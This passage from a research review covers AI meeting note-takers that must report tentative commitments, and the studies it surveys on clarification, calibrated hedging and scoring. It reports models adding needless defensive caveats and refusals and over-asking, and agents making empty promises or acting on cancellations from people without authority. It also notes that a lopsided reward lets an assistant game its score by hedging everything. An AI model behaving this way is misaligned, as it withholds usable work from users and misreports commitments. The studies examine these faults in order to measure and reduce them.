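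An unchecked record can start a dispute. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes how a scientist in New Jersey lost her job during a remote meeting and then received an AI transcript that included what her colleagues said after she left. One of them hoped to replace her with a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for discrimination in August 2026. The law firm advises organisations to review AI transcripts and summaries for accuracy and completeness.

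Some lawyers prefer that a person take the minutes. ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* reports that one of them, Doug Raymond, wants minutes that are accurate but also have "the emphasis that the board would like". A human record can therefore favour whoever commissions it, a concern Suchman also had about office software.

People can contest a record more easily if they can get the original words, but they may have no right to them. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that a trial judge in Washington state refused a patient access to the audio that doctors use to help create clinical notes. The judge considered the recording administrative, much like handwritten notes. Under a ruling like that, a patient who disputes a line such as "agreed to start the new medication" has only their own memory as evidence.

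## Whether models can notice ambiguity and learn to act on it

Readers and other programs catch too few false entries, so an assistant needs to notice the doubt about Ben's offer before it writes the note, then ask him or mark the item as unsettled. Researchers have tested whether language models can notice doubt and act on it, mostly with factual questions and simulated tasks that have a known right answer.

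### Noticing without asking

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested separately whether models can recognize ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They took 1,000 questions from a collection of real web searches, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses. Ten models answered the questions in the ordinary way, and another model checked whether the replies contained a clarifying question. In a separate test, the ten models read a definition of ambiguity and judged whether each question fitted it.

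The table gives percentages for five of the models. For the last column, the researchers supplied Wikipedia passages along with the question.

| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | Clear questions called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Asked about, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
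| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Nine of the ten models correctly labelled between 55 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 5 per cent of them. The models were worse at detecting ambiguity than the paper's title suggests, because they also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. With the two kinds of question weighted equally, the ten models classified between 51 and 62 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The few requests for clarification were also poorly targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4 per cent of the clear questions, slightly more than its rate for ambiguous ones. Making such a model ask more often would mostly produce more needless requests.

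The passages helped the models answer correctly but made them less likely to ask. They also made GPT-4o less likely to call any question ambiguous, so it recognised only 62.4 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the mere presence of a passage as a sign that the question has an answer. An assistant with access to Ben's calendar and email might write a more definite entry even if nothing in them shows what he offered.

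These models are now old, and counting clarifying questions would miss a reply that set out several readings without asking anything. But newer models have trouble too. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, pairs of tasks in simulated software. One task in each pair was fine to complete. The other differed in one detail, such as an ambiguous instruction, that made it wrong to act, and the agent was supposed to refuse or ask. An agent scored only if it got both tasks right, so an agent that always or never asked would score zero.

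The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right. On the pairs with ambiguous instructions, the top score was 53.3 per cent. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59.1 per cent of the others. In some tasks, the problem became apparent only during the work. In 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after a tool had shown it the problem.

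A model can also miss an ambiguity because it hasn't learned the alternative answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one, but a model that has learned about only one film has no basis for asking which is meant. To find out which answers a model has learned, the paper's method prompts it to list possible answers and write a more specific question for each. The model then answers each new question several times, and the method keeps the answers it gives consistently.

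In the Ben example, "take a look" makes most sense as an offer to review if a draft already exists. An assistant that has never seen the draft has less reason to suspect that Ben meant a review, and training it to ask more questions wouldn't tell it that the draft exists. Access to the team's files might, although Su and Cardie's results suggest that extra material could also make the assistant less likely to ask.

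### Asking too little and too much

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in conversations of two or three turns. Each conversation began with one of 1,020 ambiguous requests, followed by replies from a simulated user. The model was supposed to answer the request if the user clarified it precisely or refused to clarify, and to ask again if the user's reply was vague, contradictory, off topic or factually wrong. The table shows how often four of the models chose correctly after a user's reply, in per cent.

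| Model | Precise reply | Vague reply | Contradictory reply | Refusal to clarify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 72.9 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. That fits Qwen2.5 7B, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after 63 per cent of precise replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after 85 per cent of refusals. The models here had to choose explicitly between asking and answering, unlike in Su and Cardie's ordinary question test. That may explain why some asked so much more. An assistant that behaved this way might ask Ben whether he is writing the plan, then ask him again after he says yes.

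The researchers also report that models do worse as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1 scored 77.7 per cent on the first turn, 56.9 on the second and 55.9 on the third, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 87.4 to 50.6 and then 20.9. But a conversation probably counts as correct only if every choice so far was right, because for all ten models, multiplying the first-turn score by the average for choices after a reply gives the second-turn score to within a point. On that measure, a model that got 80 per cent of its choices right at every turn would score 80, 64 and 51. Much of the decline may be accumulated error, which still matters because one wrong choice can produce a false entry.

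Luo and colleagues improved two small models without training them. Their method has the model mark each needed detail as filled, missing or contradictory, guess what kind of user it has, and then decide whether to ask. The share of correct choices after a reply rose from 57.9 to 88.0 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 71.2 to 88.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but the method requires running the model five times. A note-taker could keep a similar list of owner, product and date for each task. In the Ben example, the list would show that the product and date are still open.

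### Judging a question by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual training on people's preferences between replies discourages questions. A rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a complete answer, even a presumptuous one, to a question whose benefit comes later. They therefore scored each question by the answer it eventually led to:

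1. They took questions for which several annotators had given different acceptable answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted.
2. A model that had already practised on sample clarifying questions produced six questions of its own. Another model supplied a direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replied to each question according to what that user wanted, and a model then gave its final answer.
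4. A question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer received a score in the same way, and won any tie, to discourage needless questions.
5. The model trained on pairs of replies, learning to favour the one with the higher score.

The last step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, it minimises

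loss = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π<sub>0</sub>(w)) − log(π(l)/π<sub>0</sub>(l))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π<sub>0</sub> is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the model comes to favour w over l more strongly than the copy does.

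The method worked well with models that always asked a question first. F1 scores compare the answers users received with the ones they wanted. Llama 2 scored 32.8 with the method, against 28.3 when trained with ordinary single-reply preferences. Llama 3 and Gemma improved by similar amounts.

The training taught these models more about what to ask than about when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer scored 24.3, compared with about 21 for one that always answered directly. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent if it had asked at random at the same rate. It did rather better at not asking for clarification when a question was clear and it could already answer correctly.

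### Contrasting asking with answering

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering, using a method called Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT). They started from conversations in which the right action at each turn was known. They used the original reply as the preferred one and had a stronger model write a rejected reply that took the opposite action. For example, if the right action was to ask which year a user meant, the rejected reply would guess a year and answer.

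During training, the model also writes its own reply at each turn. If it takes the wrong action, its reply becomes the rejected one. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange then becomes the preferred example if that answer is good, or the rejected example if it is bad. The model learns from its own mistakes, including questions it asked at the right time that didn't lead to a good answer. The update uses the same DPO formula.

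Chen and colleagues tested ACT on questions about financial reports, using a small model, Zephyr 7B. The table shows how well the model chose between asking and answering, on an F1 score from 0 to 100 that gives the two actions equal weight.

| Training conversations | Imitating the original replies | DPO with fixed pairs | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 |
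| 250 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |

ACT helped most when examples were few, which is encouraging for agreements, because reliably labelled meetings would be scarce. The financial questions were easier in one way, though, because the training data already recorded when a question was needed, and nobody has such a record for a remark like Ben's unless somebody asks him.

### Training only the decision

Khebour and Krishnaswamy, whose shopping test charges a tenth of a point for each question, also proposed a way to train for it. Their method, BACE, keeps the language model fixed and trains a small chooser that decides whether to ask or answer. At each turn:

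1. The fixed model writes one possible question and one possible answer.
2. The program updates its list of items the customer could still mean, using the replies so far.
3. The chooser estimates how many points each option will eventually earn, including the charge for asking.
4. The program uses the option with the higher estimate.

The chooser first learns from 150 conversations in which the researchers try both options at every turn and compare the results. It then practises on about 11,000 more and learns from the points it earns.

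Without training, the underlying model asked a question in 51.9 per cent of the cases that needed none and failed to ask one in 73.9 per cent of the ambiguous cases. Many of its questions were offers to put an item in the cart. It scored 0.486 points on average, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking.

BACE earned 0.940, compared with 0.926 for GRPO and 0.918 for ArCHer, two other reinforcement learning methods. The differences were larger in cases that needed two questions, where BACE asked exactly two and found the right item 85.3 per cent of the time, against 66.0 and 62.3 per cent for the other two methods.

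Only imitating a program that knew the right item earned 0.938, almost as much as BACE. BACE also relies on that imitation, because the fixed model that writes its questions and answers learned from the same program. The test also made it easy to decide whether to ask a question, because every system received a list of the items the customer might mean, and for a clear request that list contained only one. In over 99 per cent of its decisions, the trained chooser followed the rule of asking whenever more than one item was left.

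In the Ben example, the assistant would have to list the possible meanings itself, and it might leave out the one Ben had in mind. Separating writing from deciding would still be useful, because a company could retrain only the chooser for a support centre, where questions are burdensome, and leave the way the assistant writes unchanged.

### Matching hedges to confidence

When nobody is available to ask, an assistant can express its doubt in words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to choose words that match how sure they are. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its own training data:

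1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, the researchers work out the share of the other answers that don't contradict it, and treat this as the model's confidence.
3. A fixed table turns the confidence into a hedge. Above 0.4 and up to 0.55, the answer is "possible", up to 0.7 it is "likely", up to 0.8 "quite likely" and up to 0.9 "very likely". Above that it is "certain".
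4. Another model works the hedge into the answer, and the original model trains on the result.

The researchers measured faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between how confident a reply sounds and how confident the model is. They averaged the scores across confidence levels, so a model whose wording was unrelated to its confidence would score about 0.5. The three models they tested began at 0.52 or 0.53. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised their scores to 0.55 to 0.59, and the training raised them to 0.71 to 0.79. For the one model also tested on two other collections of questions, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

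Other work suggests that models need this kind of help. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) found that 13 models barely distinguished one hedge from another, and that the same phrase stood for different levels of confidence on different tasks. The order in which Qwen3 32B ranked its wordings by confidence looked consistent across tasks, with a correlation of 0.88. This fell to 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences with no hedge, which suggests that the model mostly distinguished hedging from not hedging.

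Models also have trouble putting probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4, describe simulated forecasts with terms ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same term for the same forecast, but their terms didn't reliably get stronger as the probability rose. Supplying the exact figures didn't solve the problem. An assistant might therefore do better to estimate a probability and let ordinary software choose the word from a fixed table.

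A more serious limitation of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning for agreements is that it matches the wording to the model's consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If an assistant reads "I can probably take a look" as a promise all ten times, the method will train it to report the promise as certain. Training would instead have to base the confidence on what people meant, or on how much people differ in how they read the remark.

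The assistant also has to distinguish Ben's hedge from its own doubt, as in "Ben said he could probably take a look; it is unclear whether he is writing the plan."

### When models add doubt that isn't there

An assistant can also be too cautious. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short project drafts into reports, adding 59 needless defensive statements and keeping only 80 per cent of the drafts' claims. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The report added that delivering the technology would not by itself show that the project had met its objectives, though nobody had suggested it would. Chang also counts cases where a writer weakens a supported claim, for example by adding "may" or "appears to".

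In meeting notes, this fault would turn Chloe's "I'll send the invoice tonight" into "Chloe indicated that she may send the invoice". The notes would no longer record a commitment, and Ana could chase Chloe for an invoice she had already promised to send.

Telling the model to avoid defensive writing cut the defensive additions to seven, but the model kept slightly fewer of the original claims and added 51 unsupported facts. Chang's solution uses separate agents to raise doubts, choose the ones worth answering and write the report, so the writer never sees the rejected doubts. This left two defensive additions and kept 93 per cent of the claims. A single sentence telling the writer to ignore doubts that weren't in the draft did about as well, with one addition and 96 per cent of the claims kept. The study is small, and another AI model judged all the results.

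Chang also found that when the writer received a list of possible objections with their probabilities and was told to ignore the unlikely ones, it still responded to an objection rated at 10 per cent. When the writer had to respond to a list of broadly worded concerns, it kept only 40 per cent of the claims that the concerns didn't address. With narrower concerns and an instruction not to weaken other claims, it kept 88 per cent. An assistant that has just listed every doubt about Ben's offer may therefore write less firmly about Chloe's invoice too. Handling each item separately might prevent this.

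Training could easily make the problem worse. Suppose an assistant loses 10 points for each false commitment it records and nothing for each one it misses. If there is a 99 per cent chance that Chloe made a promise, recording it firmly loses 0.1 points on average, while hedging loses nothing. Hedging therefore scores better whenever there is any doubt. A bonus for words like "probably" would make hedging score better even when there was no doubt, so the assistant would score highest by never stating firmly that anyone had promised anything.

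### A proposal for training on agreements

None of the studies cited here directly trained a model to report how firmly people had agreed to something. The design proposed below adapts their methods.

Each training example would start with a conversation excerpt long enough to show what the speaker was answering and how the others responded. The example would also name the speakers, state their roles, and describe any team habits the assistant would normally know about.

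The best label would come from the people involved. Soon after the meeting, before either had seen any notes, a researcher would ask Ben what he had offered and Ana what she was expecting. Each would answer in private, taking the owner, the product and the date one at a time. Matching answers would become the label. If the answers differed, the label would be "unsettled", and the assistant would score highest by flagging the item. If Ben accepted Friday only when the researcher mentioned it, the label for the date should still be "not agreed".

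When nobody is left to ask about an old recording, several annotators could label each excerpt, and the training data would keep all their labels. Suppose six of ten annotators think Ben offered to review the plan, three think he offered to write it, and one thinks he offered nothing. Following Zhang and colleagues, each label would be treated as a case in which Ben meant exactly that. The entry "Ben will review the plan" would be right in six cases, while asking Ben whether he is writing the plan, reviewing it or neither would lead to the right entry in all ten. For Chloe's invoice, all ten annotators would probably agree, so the plain entry would do as well as a question and would be preferred. The annotators' labels are still weaker evidence of what Ben meant than his own answer.

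The reward has to count both errors. With the earlier figures of 10 for a false commitment, 4 for a missed one and 1 for a question, it would look like this:

| What Ben and Ana confirm | Firm entry | Weaker entry or none | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed to write the plan by Friday | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Ben agreed to less, or to nothing | −10 | 0 | −1 |

An assistant that weakened a hundred clear promises would lose 400 points, one that asked about each would lose 100, and one that recorded them as stated would lose none. If the assistant gives a probability instead of choosing between a firm and a weak entry, the reward needs a proper scoring rule.

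The examples should also include pairs like those Liu and colleagues used to test agents. One excerpt would have Ben's actual reply, and the other would have him say, "Yes, I'll write it by Friday." An assistant that treated both replies as firm commitments, or hedged on both, would fail one of each pair. ACT's results suggest that a few hundred examples might be enough for a first trial, although agreements are probably harder than questions about financial reports.

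The simulated users in this research always know what they want, and most of the training methods assume that they reply helpfully. An assistant trained with such users would overestimate how much asking a question helps. In some training simulations, Ben should therefore ignore the question, say yes because Ana is watching, or admit that he hadn't decided.

Some examples would have no right answer even then. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studies descriptions such as "is interesting" and argues that clarifying them does not always recover a meaning the user already had. People may work out what they mean only after seeing how someone else applies their words. The team that agreed to "put reliability first this quarter" may be in the same position. Here, the training should reward an assistant for quoting the team or marking the question as open, and penalise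 it for reporting that the team chose either fewer releases or quicker replies.

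## How to test calibrated reporting

To test an assistant's notes, a tester compares them with a reference answer, the record treated as correct. The reference answer for Chloe's "I'll send the invoice tonight" is clear. Ben's "I can probably take a look" is ambiguous, and if the tester chooses the wrong kind of reference answer for it, the test may reward the guesses it was meant to catch.

### What to compare the notes with

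The simplest reference answer is one label per remark, such as "firm", "tentative" or "no commitment". This works when nearly everyone would choose the same label, but otherwise it hides the disagreement. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in summaries of short stories. One summary reports an alien abduction, although the story mentions only strange figures. Many readers accept that inference, while others object that the abduction is never stated. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 73 per cent of the claims in summaries by language models and 76 per cent of those in summaries by people, so the disagreement isn't limited to machine-written summaries.

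They instead have a model rewrite each doubtful claim to remove the ambiguity, then measure whether and how much the wording changes. Rewriting raised agreement among annotators by 21 percentage points. For the line about Ben, a rewrite would show which parts went too far, which is more useful than just labeling the line "unsupported". But the amount of rewording is a poor measure of how serious an error is, because restoring Ben's "probably" takes only one word.

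A tester can also start from the answer and write the conversation to match. Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) built FEB-30, a test of agent memory, this way in *Beyond Downstream QA*. They wrote 30 sequences of changing facts and had language models turn them into emails, meeting notes and other documents. Three other models had to agree that each document conveyed the right facts, and human reviewers still had to correct the content of 11 per cent. This method suits clear promises and later changes to them. It suits Ben's remark less well, because the answer can specify that he meant a review even though his words leave that open. The test would then mark an assistant wrong for correctly reporting that the conversation left the matter unsettled.

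Keeping all the annotators' labels preserves their disagreement. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that people continue to disagree about what a text implies even as researchers collect more ratings and vary the context. The spread of labels shows how listeners interpret Ben's words, not how likely he was to have meant a firm promise. Ten labels also give only a rough estimate. If three of the ten call his remark firm, the share among all similar annotators could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent.

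As with the training examples, a tester can ask Ben and Ana separately, before they see any notes, what they agreed to. Their answers show whether they left the meeting with the same understanding, which annotators can't determine. But the answers don't show whether an assistant could have worked this out from the transcript. If Ben privately meant to send comments and nothing in the transcript suggests it, even a perfect reader could misjudge his intention.

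Both are therefore worth using. Comparing the assistant's notes with the annotators' spread shows how well it read the conversation, and comparing them with Ben and Ana's answers shows how often the notes would mislead them. An assistant that matches the annotators but often contradicts the people involved needs to ask more questions, because better reading won't help much.

### Scoring a spread of readings

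Suppose ten annotators read Ben's remark, and three call it firm, five call it tentative, and two find no commitment. The assistant reports a probability for each label, and the tester scores the report with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each annotator, the tester gives the chosen label a value of 1 and the others 0, subtracts these values from the assistant's probabilities, and adds up the squared differences to get a score, where lower is better.

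An assistant that is certain the remark is firm scores 0 against each of the three annotators who agree and 2 against each of the other seven, for an average of 1.40. The table compares this with other reports.

| Report | Firm | Tentative | No commitment | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain it is firm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Certain it is tentative | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All three equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
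| The true spread | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.62 |

No report can do better than 0.62 here. If p stands for the true shares and q for the reported probabilities, the average score works out as

average score = Σ(q − p)² + 1 − Σp²

The assistant can't change the last two terms, which total 0.62 here and measure how much the annotators disagree. The first term is zero only when the report matches the true shares. This makes the scoring rule proper, meaning that an assistant gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

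Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the tester added up the absolute differences instead of their squares, the true spread would score 1.24, which is worse than the 1.00 for certainty about "tentative". An assistant trained or selected on that rule would learn to report the most likely label as certain. Counting how often the top label is right has a similar flaw, since it gives the same credit to an assistant that is 51 per cent sure as to one that is certain.

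The Brier score penalizes mistaking a firm promise for no commitment no more than mistaking it for a tentative one. The ranked probability score, a related proper rule, corrects this by accounting for the order of the labels. The gap between 0.62 and 0.67 is small, so Ben's remark alone can't distinguish an assistant that understood him from one that gave every label equal probability. Chloe's promise can, because if all the annotators call it firm, equal probabilities still score 0.67 and the right answer scores 0. A test therefore needs many remarks, including plenty of clear ones.

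Testers often check calibration by grouping items and asking, for example, whether about 70 per cent of the offers rated 70 per cent likely to be firm are firm. That check alone is too easy to pass. Suppose 30 of 100 loosely worded offers turn out to be firm. An assistant that rates every offer at 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user tell which offers are firm. A second assistant rates half the offers at 50 per cent and half at 10 per cent, and is right about both groups. It is equally well calibrated, but its Brier score, summed over both outcomes, is 0.34 compared with 0.42 for the first assistant, and lower is better.

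### Scoring words instead of numbers

Notes for people rarely contain probabilities, so a tester has to convert the wording into numbers. One method is to use a fixed table, like the one Eikema and colleagues used in training, that gives "likely" a set range of probabilities. This is simple and repeatable, but it assumes that readers understand "likely" as the table defines it.

Asking readers works better, though it takes more work. People who haven't seen the transcript read the note and divide 100 points among "firm", "tentative" and "no commitment". The tester then scores their average as though the assistant had reported it. Suppose readers of "Ben will deliver the migration plan by Friday" give an average of 90, 8 and 2 points. The note scores 1.19 against the ten annotators. If readers of "Ben said he can probably take a look" give an average of 20, 60 and 20, it scores 0.64, very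 close to the best possible.

This scores resolving, preserving and flagging on the same scale, even though a note that preserves the ambiguity contains no verdict to grade. It also penalises a misleading heading, such as "Action items" above Ben's exact words. The readers should resemble the people who will use the notes.

The owner, the product and the date each need their own score, because one overall grade would conceal which part to fix.

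### Deciding what counts as a commitment

Tests that count commitments can differ widely. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises made by AI agents, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that can't run again until the user writes. Its detector uses a language model to list each promised action, who is supposed to perform it and what should trigger it. The detector has no information about which tools the chatbot has, so those tools can't influence what it counts as a promise.

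Its rules exclude from commitments any statements of ability ("I can set reminders"), suggestions to the user and polite closings such as "feel free to ask anytime". Offers are counted separately. Ben's "I can probably take a look" would be a statement of ability or an offer, so it wouldn't count as a commitment. These rules make sense for a chatbot describing its features, but in a meeting people often accept work by saying they can do it.

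Tang and colleagues compared the detector with DailyDialog, a set of conversations in which annotators had marked commissives. Of 300 utterances, half carried that label. The detector found only 20 per cent of these, and a third of the utterances it flagged didn't carry the label. Agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.10). They had expected this, because DailyDialog's label also covers accepting or declining an offer and actions within the conversation itself. Anyone testing a note-taker should therefore publish their definition with worked examples, including hard ones like Ben's.

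### Counting false and missed commitments separately

The more harmful assistant can have the higher overall accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 remarks are promises. Assistant A records 38 of them, along with 12 commitments that nobody made. Assistant B records only 20 of the promises but no false commitments. The last column counts a harm of 10 for each false commitment and 4 for each missed one, as earlier.

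| Assistant | False commitments | Missed commitments | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 86% | 128 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80 |

A is more accurate but does more harm. It would be the better choice if the two errors were equally bad, so a tester should publish both error rates and let each team weight them itself. Assigning a task to the wrong person counts as both errors, because the notes then record a false commitment for one colleague and omit the real one for another.

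Tang and colleagues follow a similar rule. Whenever they report how often an agent makes a bad promise, they also report how often it refuses something it could have done. In one experiment, they told agents to schedule any later action immediately or admit that they couldn't do it. When the agents had a scheduling tool, failures fell by 4.4 percentage points, but needless refusals rose by 8.8 points. Reporting only the drop in failures would have made the instruction look like a plain improvement.

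### Changing one hedge or one speaker

A tester can find out what an assistant responds to by making one small change to a transcript and comparing the two notes. For the Ben example, useful changes include these:

| Change to the transcript | What should happen to the note |
|---|---|
| Ben says "I'll take a look" without "probably" | His offer becomes firmer, but he still offers only to look |
| Ben says "I can probably write it" | The task becomes writing the plan, and the offer stays tentative |
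| Ben, not Chloe, says "Friday would be good" | Friday becomes a date that Ben proposed himself |
| Ana, not Ben, says "Ben can probably take a look" | The note reports Ana's suggestion and no offer from Ben |
| Ana says "customer call" instead of "client call" | Nobody's commitment changes |

The last pair is a control in which only the name of the call changes. If the wording about Ben still grows stronger, the assistant's choice of words is partly random, and the tester should run every pair several times before drawing conclusions. Another control swaps the speakers' job titles and keeps their words the same. Ana's role can affect whether her "Great" settles the date, but giving Ben a more senior title shouldn't make his offer firmer.

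Human annotators should label both versions of each pair, because an edit may not have the intended effect. Subbiah and colleagues had a model write some claims meant to be clear and others meant to be open to dispute. All three annotators agreed on 56 per cent of the claims meant to be clear and 27 per cent of the others. The edits worked on average, but annotators still disagreed about many of the supposedly clear claims.

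### Promises that people later change

A note that is correct when written can be wrong two days later. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, also study promises made by AI agents, this time in a workplace group chat. In one of their 1,440 scripted episodes, Alice asks an assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. A later attempt to cancel may come from Alice, a colleague she has put in charge of the matter, another colleague, her manager or a bot. The speaker may cancel directly, hint, claim that Alice no longer needs the room, or say that the room is unavailable. In some episodes, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all.

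Wei and colleagues hold that only the person owed the action, or someone authorised by that person or by the organisation's policy, can release a promise. They count two errors: dropping a promise because someone without that right told the agent to, and carrying out a promise after a valid release.

Without a stated policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69 per cent of runs after the person owed the promise had directly cancelled it. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did so, but it dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. When a colleague tried to revive a cancelled request, five of the six models acted on it in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8 per cent.

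The researchers also ran episodes in which nobody cancelled anything. Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 31 per cent of those, so some of the times it seemed to obey a colleague's cancellation, it had forgotten the promise. A test of meeting notes also needs cases without a cancellation. If an assistant loses a third of all tasks after a week of unrelated messages, a missing task doesn't prove that it misread a cancellation.

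The experiment with a written ledger is closest to note-taking. Five models each kept a list of promises and updated it as messages arrived. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6 per cent of released promises, down from 67 per cent. But without a rule about who may release a promise, the models recorded an invalid cancellation as a release in 42 to 85 per cent of runs. With both the ledger and the rule, GPT-6 Luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the rule alone.

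In a meeting, Ben would owe the action to Ana, and the assistant would only keep the record. A test could start with a version in which Ben clearly promises the plan and then add one later message:

| Later message | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Ana tells Ben she no longer needs the plan | Ana released him |
| Ben says he can't finish by Friday | Ben has warned Ana, and she hasn't yet replied |
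| Ben proposes Monday and Ana agrees | The date is Monday, with the old date kept in the history |
| Chloe says Ana no longer needs the plan | The promise stands, and Chloe's report needs checking with Ana |
| Ana cancels, and Chloe then says to go ahead | The promise is still cancelled |

Test designers should read the failed episodes, because flaws in the test may have caused some of them. In one type of episode, Wei and colleagues had an agent promise to post an announcement, but the request left out the text. GPT-6.1 Sol sensibly asked for it, but the scripted reply didn't supply it, and the scoring counted a dropped promise every time. Excluding those episodes raised the model's rate of wrongly dropping promises, after subtracting forgetting, from 11 to 27 per cent, because the flaw had inflated the estimate of forgetting.

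### Reading the memory itself

Testers usually check an agent's memory by asking it questions. Toma and colleagues also read what the agent had stored after each new document. On average, the stored facts scored 60.6 per cent and the answers 48.8 per cent. In about a fifth of the sequences, the agent would have passed under one method and failed under the other. An agent may store Ben's offer correctly but fail to find it when Ana asks, in which case it needs better search. It may also store the offer wrongly and still piece together a good answer from other fragments, in which case it needs better notes.

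They also measured how often the memory missed a needed update and how often it made an unnecessary one. It changed in 73.6 per cent of the steps where it should have, and in 22.2 per cent of the steps that only confirmed what it already contained. For Ben, a new date should change the entry, but Chloe mentioning the plan again should not. The system was instructed to update a fact when in doubt, which may explain some of the unnecessary changes.

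Those instructions also require a confidence grade for each item extracted from a document: high if the document explicitly states the item, medium if people discussed it without finalising it, and low if the system inferred it.

This scale doesn't separate a weak offer from weak evidence of one. Ben stated his offer explicitly, which suggests "high", but the offer was tentative, so a note-taker needs one field for how firm the offer was and another for how strong the evidence is. The system also adds 0.1 to a stored fact's confidence whenever another item supports it, so two mentions of "Ben's plan" by Chloe could raise the confidence from 0.6 to 0.8. Toma and colleagues tested the stored facts but not how accurately the system assigned the three grades, so the scheme is a useful idea whose reliability is unknown.

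### Checklists for certainty

A tester can ask a model several narrow questions about a note instead of asking whether the note is accurate. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 questions to judge summaries. A language model answers each with a score from 1 to 10, and a small program trained on English examples converts the scores into a verdict.

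Six of the questions come under the heading "Certainty Calibration". They ask whether the summary:

- presents a tentative or conditional claim as certain
- adds confidence or precision that the source lacks
- keeps the source's distinctions between, for example, "possible" and "likely"
- leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests"
- credits claims to the same people or evidence as the source
- turns a preliminary idea into an established fact

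Other questions in the list ask whether the summary attributes a statement or action to the wrong person, or reports a planned action as done. Most of these are easy to apply to meeting notes.

Four of the six questions test only for overstated certainty, so an assistant that hedged everything would do well on them. A checklist for agreements should also cover whether the note adds a hedge the speaker didn't use, assigns someone a date that only another person mentioned, or treats silence as consent. If the tester averages the answers, a high score has to mean the same thing for every question, but yes is a bad answer to "Does the note omit a hedge?" and a good answer to "Does the note keep the speaker's wording?"

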